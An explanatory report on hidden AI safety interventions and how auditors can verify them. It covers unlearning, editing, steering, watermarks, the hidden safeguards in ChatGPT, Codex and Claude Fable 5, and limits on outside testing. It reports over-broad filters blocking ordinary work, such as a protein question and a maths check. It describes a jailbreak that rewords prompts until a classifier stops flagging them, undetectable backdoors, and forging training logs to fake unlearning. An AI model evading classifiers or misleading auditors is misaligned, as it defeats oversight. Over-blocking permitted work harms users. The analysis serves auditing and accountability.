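# Invisible Safety Interventions and the Evidence Auditors Need

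## Interventions meant to leave no trace, and what an auditor needs

A safety intervention is a deliberate change to an AI model, or to the system that serves it, meant to reduce harm or misuse. A developer might remove a chatbot's knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus, correct its answers about a drug, or put a hidden mark in the text it writes. Developers usually claim that the model can no longer do a particular thing and that nothing else has changed, so the chatbot still writes code and answers history questions exactly as before.

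An auditor is a party independent of the developer who checks a stated claim about a model or service. An auditor can partly test the first claim by asking the model about viruses. The second claim makes the job harder, because if the change shows nowhere else, an outsider has very little to examine. Developers still have good reason to want such a change, since customers pay for the abilities it leaves intact.

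### Four ways to change a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. The model uses the weights to turn the input into layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Unlearning and model editing change the weights, steering changes the activations, and watermarking usually changes how the software draws tokens. The target of an intervention is the knowledge, requests or outputs that the developer means to affect, and a side effect is any change in behaviour outside the target.

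Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, chosen data or knowledge. In the standard formulation, which *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) sets out, the developer draws up a forget set of knowledge to remove and a retain set of knowledge to preserve. The method takes the original weights and both sets and returns new weights. The strictest test of forgetting compares the result with a model that never saw the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact unlearning this way, requiring the new model to follow the same distribution as a model retrained from scratch without the data to forget. This is written w′ ~ A(D_r), where w′ is the new model, A is the training procedure and D_r is the remaining training data. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many methods only approximate its result. Gradient ascent,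 for instance, adjusts the weights to raise the model's error on the forget set.

Evaluators usually check the rest of the model by measuring accuracy on the retain set, which should not change. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) adds a win rate, based on a judge's comparison of the unlearned model's replies with the original's. The ideal score is near 0.5, meaning that the judge prefers neither. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines the retain set as "every fact disjoint from the forget target".

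Model editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of editing a model to say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. The method treats part of one layer as a lookup table, a matrix W that maps a key (a vector standing for the subject) to a value (a vector holding what the model recalls about it). If K and V are the keys and values already in the table, and k* and v* are the new pair, the edit replaces W with the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*. The constraint makes the Space Needle's key return the value for Paris, while the minimisation keeps the edit as close to invisible as possible in the other entries.

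Researchers score an edit partly by its specificity, also called locality. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a model edited on some other subject should still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Papers measure specificity differently. On one of their benchmarks, Meng and colleagues count how often the edited model answers an unrelated question correctly. *MetaKE* (2026) counts how often the model's top answer matches the one it gave before the edit, so it rewards unchanged answers even when they are wrong.

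Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. An activation H becomes H + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A simple way to find v is to take the difference between the model's average activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that lack it. The standard check is whether the model's general ability stays the same. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give steered and unsteered models the same tests of fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse, and define the side effect on each test as the unsteered score minus the steered one. Ideally this is zero, but the answers can still differ, since the steered model may get some questions wrong that it used to get right and gain as many others. The result also depends on which tests are used, and according to *Forecasting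 Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), researchers typically look for side effects only after steering, on a small set of metrics they picked by hand.

A watermark is a statistical or cryptographic signal placed in outputs so that someone can recognise their origin later. One well-known scheme, which *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains and builds on, replaces the random draw of each token with a choice that only looks random. A secret key and the last few tokens generate a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and the software picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the key yields an R of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The scores are about 0.37 and 0.70, so the software picks "dog". Across all keys, it would pick "cat" exactly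 70% of the time. Someone who holds the key can recompute the R values and see that the chosen tokens have high ones far more often than chance allows.

The measure here is unchanged text quality, and its strongest form is a mathematical property called non-distortion. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which describes the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, distinguishes several grades of non-distortion. The weakest requires each token to keep its original probability, averaged over the random seed. Stronger grades extend the guarantee to a whole reply or a series of replies. Some other schemes distort the probabilities by design, raising those of tokens on a secret list.

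### Invisible to whom

An intervention is invisible to an observer who can detect no sign of it, so calling one invisible requires saying to whom. Users are the easiest to hide an intervention from because they see one conversation at a time and have nothing to compare it with. Anthropic relied on this in 2026, when it wrote that certain safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later told Fortune (2026) that it would reverse this choice.

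An outside tester uses the same interface but sends thousands of prompts and compares the replies statistically. In the basic form of the watermark from the cat and dog example, as Sander and colleagues note, the same prompt under the same key always produces the same text. Asking a question twenty times therefore reveals a repetition that someone who asks it once will never notice.

An inspector who has the model's weights and an older copy can subtract one set of weights from the other to see that something changed, though perhaps not what. Without an older copy, the inspector has to look for a trace, a measurable sign that an intervention took place. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) defines this as the task of deciding whether a fact the model states came from its original training or from a later edit. The paper distinguishes an investigator who can read the model's activations from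 one who sees only its output probabilities. An inspector who has only the weights can miss steering and sampling-based watermarks, because the steering vector and the watermark key may be stored in the surrounding software.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) point out in *Steering Awareness* that researchers who steer models during safety tests commonly assume, without saying so, that the model cannot tell it is being steered. They ask whether a model can report that someone added a vector to its activations and name the concept the vector encodes. This matters for audits because a model that detects steering could answer differently under test, and the tester would then misread the result.

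### What an auditor can reach

The literature sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, which is too coarse for invisible interventions. The division below draws mainly on the methods listed in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Output-only | Send prompts and read replies |
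| Extended queries | Also query earlier checkpoints or versions without safety training, and switch filters off |
| Partial inside access | Also see token probabilities and some activations, or train the model further on chosen data |
| Full inside access | Examine weights, activations and training records, and test the safety filters separately |

Charnock and colleagues count the first two rows together as black-box access, though an auditor who can switch off a filter learns things that no customer can. The term "grey-box" is more confusing because its meaning varies between papers. Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses it for access to server logs, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and tool records,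 but not the weights. Two auditors could therefore both report grey-box access without having seen any of the same material. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) puts records in a separate category, using "outside-the-box" for access to code, documentation, data and internal test results.

For these interventions, a developer can often help an auditor most by providing a reference model, a copy without the intervention. Nearly every quality measure above is a difference between a changed model and an unchanged one. The developer can calculate it because they have both, but a customer of an online service usually has only the changed model and may not know it was changed. Exact unlearning is even harder to check because the proper reference is a model retrained without the forgotten data, which the developer may never have built.

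### Four claims that need different evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The statement "We made the model safe and changed nothing else" combines at least four such claims.

The first claim is that the intervention exists, meaning that the developer ran the unlearning procedure and customers now use the resulting model. An auditor can examine one set of weights while the company serves another. Brundage and colleagues expect a check against this only at the second of their four assurance levels and above. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what company staff tell them.

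The second claim is that the intervention works on its target. For unlearning, Xue and colleagues write this as a yes-or-no test V(w′, D_f), where D_f is the data to forget, and divide verification methods into two kinds. Behavioural verification compares the model's replies to questions about D_f with those of a model that never saw it. Parametric verification compares the weights. Either claim can be true without the other. A procedure may run and leave the knowledge in place. A model that has undergone no unlearning may also fail every question about viruses, because a filter blocks the questions or because it never knew the answers.

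The third claim, that there are no side effects, covers every prompt outside the target, so one clear counterexample refutes it and no finite set of tests can fully confirm it. In practice, the auditor and the developer have to agree on which tests count and how large a difference they will tolerate.

The fourth claim, about scope, is that the developer applies the intervention only to the requests, customers or products it has named. An auditor cannot verify this from the weights alone, because the serving system may control when a steering vector is switched on or a request is sent to a different model. The auditor would want configuration files and logs, and some way to check that the logs are complete.

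### The trade-off

Let M₀(x) be the distribution of the reference model's replies to a prompt x, and M₁(x) the distribution of the changed model's replies. The strongest form of the third claim is that M₁(x) = M₀(x) for every x outside the target. Any reply to such a prompt is then exactly as likely with the intervention as without it, so even a million replies should not change an auditor's opinion about whether the intervention exists. Success on the third claim therefore removes the evidence for the first claim that is easiest to collect, since collecting it requires only access to outputs and no knowledge of the target.

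The equality rarely holds exactly. A non-distortionary watermark satisfies it on average over possible keys, but a real service uses only one key or a few. Edits and steering vectors also affect behavior they weren't meant to change. An outside tester can hope to find these imperfections, within limits that theorists have proved. They also create an awkward incentive, because a clumsy intervention is easier to verify from outside than a careful one.

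Prompts on the topics an intervention targets can still provide evidence, but the auditor has to know which topics those are, and a developer may be reluctant to publish a list of dangerous questions. Even with the list, a failed answer about viruses is about equally consistent with unlearning, a filter, a steering vector and ignorance. Finding no side effects doesn't help either, because a developer who did nothing would also pass that test.

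An intervention is auditable when there is enough evidence for an auditor to confirm or refute the developer's claim about it without relying on the developer's word. A clumsy intervention may leave some of that evidence by accident, but the developer of a careful one has to provide it deliberately, either by giving the auditor access to the model or its records, or by proving what it ran.

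## Hidden safeguards in ChatGPT, Codex and Claude

Between September 2025 and June 2026, outsiders learned of three safeguards that users could easily miss. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex sent some requests to a different model, and users found the other model's name in technical data. Anthropic's safeguard for Claude Fable 5 weakened the model's answers without switching models, so users had no other model's name to find. People learned of it from an Anthropic safety document.

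### ChatGPT, September 2025

OpenAI announced this safeguard in advance but gave little detail. In its blog post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company wrote that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI gave the example of a conversation with signs of "acute distress" and explained that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The post did not mention whether ChatGPT would tell users about a switch.

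On 27 September a post on X drew attention to the fact that ChatGPT was already switching between models. The next day the pseudonymous Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 ChatGPT exchanges using telemetry, technical data about each exchange that the chat window does not display. One field showed that an automatic switcher was on. Another named the model that had replied, "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

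Lex also tried to work out what triggered the switch. The prompt "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model (Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot). Lex concluded that OpenAI was redirecting friendly or personal messages as well as those showing signs of distress. The telemetry is good evidence that a switch took place, because OpenAI's own software produced it, but the evidence for Lex's explanation is weaker. It comes from one person's conversations, and OpenAI says its router chooses a model based on the conversation's context, so earlier messages could explain why the two prompts went to different models.

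Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching on 28 September in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley described the triggers as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is broader than acute distress. The system switched models message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users received no notice, and Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, added that they could not turn the switching off. Some users may have seen a label, since an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes replies labelled GPT-5 in a conversation set to GPT-4o.

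OpenAI continued to switch models for sensitive messages but changed where it sent them. According to OpenAI's October document *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), these messages would now go to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025) quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT would continue to name the active model when asked. This disclosure is limited because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. Their question is also a new message, which the router may send to a different model from the one that wrote the suspicious reply.

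### Codex, February 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, it considered the model a greater cybersecurity risk than its predecessors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was restricting high-risk uses and opening a trusted-access programme for vetted security professionals. Within Codex, classifiers (automated systems that sort requests) checked for suspicious activity, and GPT-5.2 answered the requests they flagged instead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

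On 12 February a paying user noticed that Codex became slower during the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the record of a completed response. The user's post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), includes the log entry. Without that entry the user would have had only a suspicion, because slowness and an odd feeling have many possible causes.

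A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a plan, apparently from OpenAI, to later add notifications to every version of Codex. It also quotes a rule that developers using the API, which lets other programs use the model, would receive an error with the code "cyber_policy" if their traffic looked suspicious enough. A company could therefore apply much the same restriction openly in one product and silently in another.

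OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page later listed two signs of rerouting, an entry in the request logs and a notice in the command-line version of Codex, and said that notices elsewhere would follow. The blog guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that the app also had a notice by the end of April. The guide adds that after repeated flags, OpenAI reroutes all of an account's requests until the user resolves the flags or the restriction lapses. It also points to dozens of reports on the code-sharing site GitHub from people who believed that Codex had flagged legitimate work. OpenAI continued the rerouting after users discovered it, as it had with ChatGPT, but made it visible in Codex.

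### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected partners, and adds safeguards for general use. According to the launch announcement, these safeguards covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). If a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it and the user would see a notice.

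The safeguards also covered a fourth area, "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced large language models), which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety tests. The examples were software for the first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model in these cases, and that users would not see the safeguards at work. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces it in full, and Willison and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quote long extracts.

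Anthropic named steering, prompt modification and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods but did not specify which it was using. Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that engineers can store separately from the main model. In a later version of the card, Anthropic described the safeguard as "runtime modification", which an inspection of the weights alone could have missed.

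Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This suggests a heavy effect on a few customers. If those organisations sent all the affected requests and each had an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests. Companies that build AI models probably send far more traffic than average, which would lower the share. Still, an AI developer can infer very little from the 0.03% figure about its own chance of getting a weakened answer.

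Some press coverage got the mechanism wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model for someone building an AI system, but that arrangement replaced the hidden safeguard. The hidden safeguard kept the same model and made it less useful, so a user who checked the logs, as the Codex user had, would presumably have found the expected model name. It also wasn't aimed at distillation, which was one of the three areas with visible notices.

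Readers found the passage within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. They had two separate complaints. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while denying that use to others. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected to the secrecy, calling it "appalling" to lose access in "an under the table fashion". The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes only the second complaint. It accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but calls the original arrangement "a serious mistake".

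On 10 June Anthropic told journalists that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". As Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out, the restriction itself remained. The company also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a reason the original passage had not mentioned, which was to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

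#### The revised system card

According to the 11 June changelog entry in the current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rewrote section 1.5 to describe a visible fallback. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the latest Opus model now answers flagged requests, and users learn which model answered. A program using the API gets a refusal with a category and a reason, unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over. The 25 June entry covers other changes, such as correcting the summary's alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low".

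In the changelog, Anthropic lists the sections it altered and gives broad reasons, which is better than replacing them silently. But section 1.5 no longer contains the list of methods or the 0.03% estimate. An auditor checking those claims would have to rely on an old copy or on bloggers' quotations.

Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier safeguard (how well their behaviour matched what the company intended). The footnote was in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. The hidden safeguard would have made that risk harder to investigate, because if a tester found that Fable 5 gave another AI developer suspiciously poor help, the cause could have been either a misaligned model or the safeguard working as designed.

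Section 7.6 contains information no outside tester could have obtained. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The company compares this with "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in an earlier model. It then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and internal activity, and found no more in the launched version than in the model without the safeguard.

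These prototypes had side effects well beyond making advice about training language models less useful. Anthropic could see them because it could compare the prototypes with the unmodified model and measure activations. For the launched version, though, section 7.6 gives a result only for apparent distress. It does not give a rate of reasoning failures, which would more directly test Anthropic's original expectation of "minimal behavioral impact" outside the target.

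### The arguments about hiding a safeguard

Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard would spare ordinary users from mistakes. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives" (harmless requests that the classifier flags).

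Visible safeguards might lead to more false positives. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score and flags everything above a threshold. When users can see the flag, an attacker can keep rewording a forbidden request until a version gets through. The developer can make this harder by lowering the threshold, but then the classifier also flags many harmless requests that look slightly similar. When users can't see the flag, an attacker learns much less from each attempt, so the developer can set a higher threshold. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives boundary-point jailbreaking as a real example of such an attack. This method, from the UK's AI Security Institute, improves its prompts step by step based on whether a classifier flags them.

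The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic, if hiding safeguards works so well, didn't hide them for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be worse. One answer is that it had less need to, since it had spent months improving its other safeguards, according to an archived copy of the launch announcement. But Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, so biology users would have gained the most from a narrower, hidden filter. Perhaps Anthropic thought that weakening answers about training software was enough for its purpose but that even a weakened answer about a pathogen was too dangerous, though it has not given that explanation.

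Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the secrecy would fool a serious opponent. One commenter argued that a state-backed team would learn to recognise weakened answers after a few hours of studying the pattern, so the secrecy would fool only ordinary users. Another replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen Mythos 5's full ability at AI research. An outsider auditing the safeguard would have had the same problem, because only Anthropic and its partners had access to the natural reference model.

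Critics first point to the errors that the secrecy was meant to reduce. A user who sees a mistaken flag can complain, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits such complaints with much of the past improvement in Anthropic's filters. When a safeguard is hidden, the user sees only a disappointing answer, so the developer loses a source of information about errors and some of the pressure to fix them.

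Secrecy would also have let Anthropic gradually apply the safeguard to more topics. Users might have noticed that Fable 5 was getting worse without knowing why, and models and products can get worse for other reasons too. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026 developers had complained about quiet changes that they believed had degraded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The most serious objection, though, applies even to a safeguard that never makes a mistake or expands. Users who know that some answers are secretly weakened, but not which ones, have reason to doubt any poor answer on a related subject. The essay reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author had spoken to could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 as a result. A visible notice removes much of this doubt, because users who don't see one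 know that the safeguard hasn't changed their answer. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% did not account for this doubt, which mainly affects people whose requests are never flagged.

### What happened after the reversal

Anthropic warned that the change would bring more false positives, and at least one user soon reported a likely case in a comment on the essay. The user had asked Fable 5 to check possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and try to fix it, and the system switched to Opus 4.8. The example supports Anthropic's warning, because checking a paper's mathematics is very different from building a frontier model. It also supports the critics, because the user thought the work was high quality and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

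According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after an export-control directive from the US government. The hidden safeguard had lasted a few days at most and its visible replacement had barely begun, so there was little time to collect more evidence. Fable 5 was back in use by August, but the interruption makes it hard to compare error rates before and after the safeguard became visible.

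The safeguards that were visible from the start provide better evidence that such filters can be very broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, although the same question later received a normal answer. Anthropic's system card reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials and fell back to Opus 4.8 for the rest of each one. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88.0%, so the gap is a rough measure of how much the safeguards lowered the score. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.03%, which concerned all traffic and a different safeguard, but they show how much ordinary work a visible filter can interrupt.

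Notices also help people who test a model from outside. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks on one benchmark, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards had handed to Opus 4.8. The article objects that nobody outside Anthropic can measure Fable 5's own ability directly, and that the company can retune the filters at any time. Both objections are fair, but the notices at least let testers separate the affected tasks from the others. A hidden safeguard would have mixed weakened answers into the overall score without marking them.

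In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Engineers rewrote the rules for which requests the classifier should flag, asked internal and external experts for comments, and then retrained the classifier on new data. The retrained classifier still blocked professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology.

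The 85% figure means that the new biology filter blocked roughly 15 of every 100 requests the first one had blocked. If Anthropic drew the new line in the right place, about 85 of those 100 were harmless enough to answer. The company had deliberately accepted a less precise filter because a narrower one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For frontier LLM development, it gave up openness instead, hiding a narrow filter so that it could release the model on time.

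This history supports Anthropic's claim that a visible filter built in a hurry will flag a great deal of harmless work. It can't confirm Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard made very few mistakes, because only Anthropic could count them. The critics were right that people could see and report errors in the visible filter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose harmless requests had triggered it, sometimes stopping a session partway through a task. It is less clear whether their complaints led to the August update, since Anthropic mentions expert feedback in its account of the work but does not say what part users' reports played. Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard too soon for anyone to find out whether it would spread to new topics, as some had feared.

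### What the cases leave unknown

In these cases, two leading AI companies put safeguards into widely used products without telling users when the safeguards applied. ChatGPT and Codex users discovered OpenAI's by finding a model's name in data that the company's software had produced, and readers of the Fable 5 system card learned of Anthropic's from a passage the company had chosen to publish. None of these discoveries required a statistical test of the model's answers.

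These cases include only the hidden safeguards that became public, so they can't show how many others exist. If a company steered a model's answers as Anthropic had proposed, reported the usual model name in its logs and published nothing about it, outsiders would have to detect a change in the answers themselves. That could take a very large number of queries if the safeguard affected only three requests in 10,000.

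The same difficulty applies when a company says it has withdrawn a safeguard. A fallback notice shows Fable 5 users that a visible safeguard now exists, but not that Anthropic has switched off the hidden one.

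## What has been proved about testing from outside

An outside tester who suspects that a company has changed a model has to find the evidence in the model's replies. There is a proven mathematical limit on how much evidence those replies can contain, whatever prompts the tester chooses. A separate result about unlearning shows that even an auditor who has the model's weights faces difficulties.

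### How much the replies can reveal

Suppose a tester is talking to either the reference model or the changed model and has to say which. The tester's advantage is the probability of answering "changed" when talking to the changed model, minus the probability of giving that answer when talking to the reference model. A tester who flips a coin has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

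The limit on this advantage depends on the total variation distance between the two models' replies. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If both models answer a question only "yes" or "no", and the reference model says "yes" 70% of the time while the changed model does so 69% of the time, the distance is 0.01.

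Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two models' replies to any one prompt. Then n queries give the tester an advantage of at most nε. To see why, imagine running the models side by side, with their random draws linked so that their replies match as often as possible. Under the best linking, the two replies to a prompt differ with probability equal to their total variation distance, which is at most ε. The probability of at least one mismatch in n prompts is therefore at most nε. Without a mismatch, the tester sees the same text from both models and can't tell them apart. The bound still holds if the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, because identical replies lead to the same next prompt.

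ε also limits the side effects of an intervention. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, the two models' average scores on a prompt can differ by at most ε, so a small ε on ordinary prompts protects ordinary users. But a small ε also makes the models harder to tell apart. With an ε of 0.001, 100 ordinary prompts give a tester an advantage of at most 0.1, so a tester who starts with even odds will be right at most 55% of the time. If the developer halves ε, the tester needs twice as many prompts before the bound allows the same advantage.

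The reverse doesn't hold, because a change can be obvious without doing any harm. A model that started every reply with the same code word would have an ε of 1 and could be just as useful as before. The bound therefore allows a developer to preserve quality and still leave evidence of the change.

The bound also requires ε to cover each reply given all the earlier ones. The watermark in the cat and dog example doesn't meet this condition. To a tester without the key, the first watermarked reply has the same probabilities as an unmarked one, but repeating the prompt reveals the watermark.

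Testers often do much worse than nε. Suppose ε is 0.01 because the changed model gives one reply in a hundred that the reference model would never give. About 300 queries then have a 95% chance of producing such a reply. If ε is 0.01 because "yes" has become slightly rarer, as in the earlier example, a standard test, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, needs about 33,000 prompts to each model. The number of queries grows like 1/ε in the first case and 1/ε² in the second. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) deals with services that send only some requests to a substitute model. Its audit counts replies that point to the substitute, and the number of queries it needs depends on how much more often the substitute gives those replies than the reference does.

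Measuring the size of a difference can take far more queries than detecting it. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) compares methods for estimating the distance between two text generators. For texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of m, one earlier method that relies on sampled text needs on the order of L³m/a⁵ queries to estimate the distance to within an error of a. A method that can also read the models' token probabilities needs on the order of L/a². Halving the allowed error multiplies the first number of queries by 32 and the second by 4, so auditors have good reason to ask for token probabilities.

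### A hypothetical safeguard

Suppose a safeguard fires on 0.03% of ordinary requests, the share Anthropic once estimated for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The rest of this example is invented. The safeguard lowers the model's success rate from 70% to 60% on the tasks it targets.

An auditor who doesn't know the target might start by sending random ordinary requests. The chance that n requests all miss the safeguard is (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 10,000 requests. But an auditor who triggers the safeguard once may still not discover it, because the result is one answer that was somewhat more likely to be wrong, among 10,000 that may include thousands of ordinary mistakes.

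An auditor who knows the target and has a reference model can give both models the same kind of task and compare their success rates. For a two-sided test at the standard levels, the number of prompts per model is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. A small team could run this test in an afternoon.

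If the auditor has the reference model but not the target, collecting 350 affected requests from ordinary traffic takes about 1.2 million requests to each model. This assumes that the auditor can identify the affected requests afterwards. If not, the ten-point drop is spread over all the traffic and lowers the overall success rate by only 0.003 percentage points. If ordinary tasks also succeed about 70% of the time, the same formula gives roughly 3.7 billion requests per model.

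Random requests are an especially poor guide when a safeguard mainly affects a few customers. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested where snow is rare and then goes to a driver in a snowy region. Suppose triggers make up a share ε of the test prompts and a larger share δ of one customer's prompts, and each trigger changes the model's average score by L. The effect on that customer is then δL. Srivastava proves that any estimate of this effect from m random test prompts has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. If ε is 0.0003 and m is 1,000, this bound is more than 18% of the effect, even if a single triggered reply would reveal the safeguard.

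Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each prompt after reading the earlier replies. If a random rule scatters the triggers across all possible prompts, each new prompt is still a trigger with probability ε, so m prompts include at least one trigger with probability at most mε. Real safeguards are usually easier to find because they target topics, and finding one trigger suggests where to look next. A published description helps even more. Once Anthropic had named frontier LLM development in its system card, an auditor could have written relevant prompts immediately.

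All these limits apply even to testers with unlimited computing power, and real testers can face worse ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), for example, shows that someone who trains a model can plant some kinds of behaviour that no efficient test will detect.

### Why final weights can't prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor who has a model's weights proves very little about unlearning by establishing that training without the deleted record could have produced them. Training with the record may have produced the same weights.

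Their argument concerns minibatch stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. At each step, the software takes a batch of training examples. For each example it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that example would change if each weight rose slightly. It then multiplies the average gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

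The update depends only on the average gradient of the batch. Suppose a model has a single weight of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. A batch of two records with gradients {1, 3} has an average of 2, so the weight falls to 9.8. A batch with gradients {2, 2} has the same average, so it produces the same weight. If the record with gradient 3 belongs to Alice, the second batch produces the same model without using her record.

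A developer could use this to fake the removal of Alice's record. Suppose the auditor asks for a training log, which lists the saved weights at each step (checkpoints) and the batch that led from each checkpoint to the next. The auditor reruns every step and accepts it if the result is within a small tolerance of the next checkpoint. Some tolerance is usually necessary because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to another. The developer then proceeds as follows:

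1. Train the model on all the data, including Alice's record, and keep the log.
2. When Alice asks for deletion, find every step whose batch contained her record.
3. For each of those steps, search the remaining data for a batch that gives nearly the same update from the same checkpoint.
4. Put the new batches into the log and leave every checkpoint as it was.

The auditor reruns the steps, finds each one within tolerance and accepts a log in which Alice's record never appears. The final weights are the same ones the developer had before her request. Thudi and colleagues call replacing batches in this way "forging".

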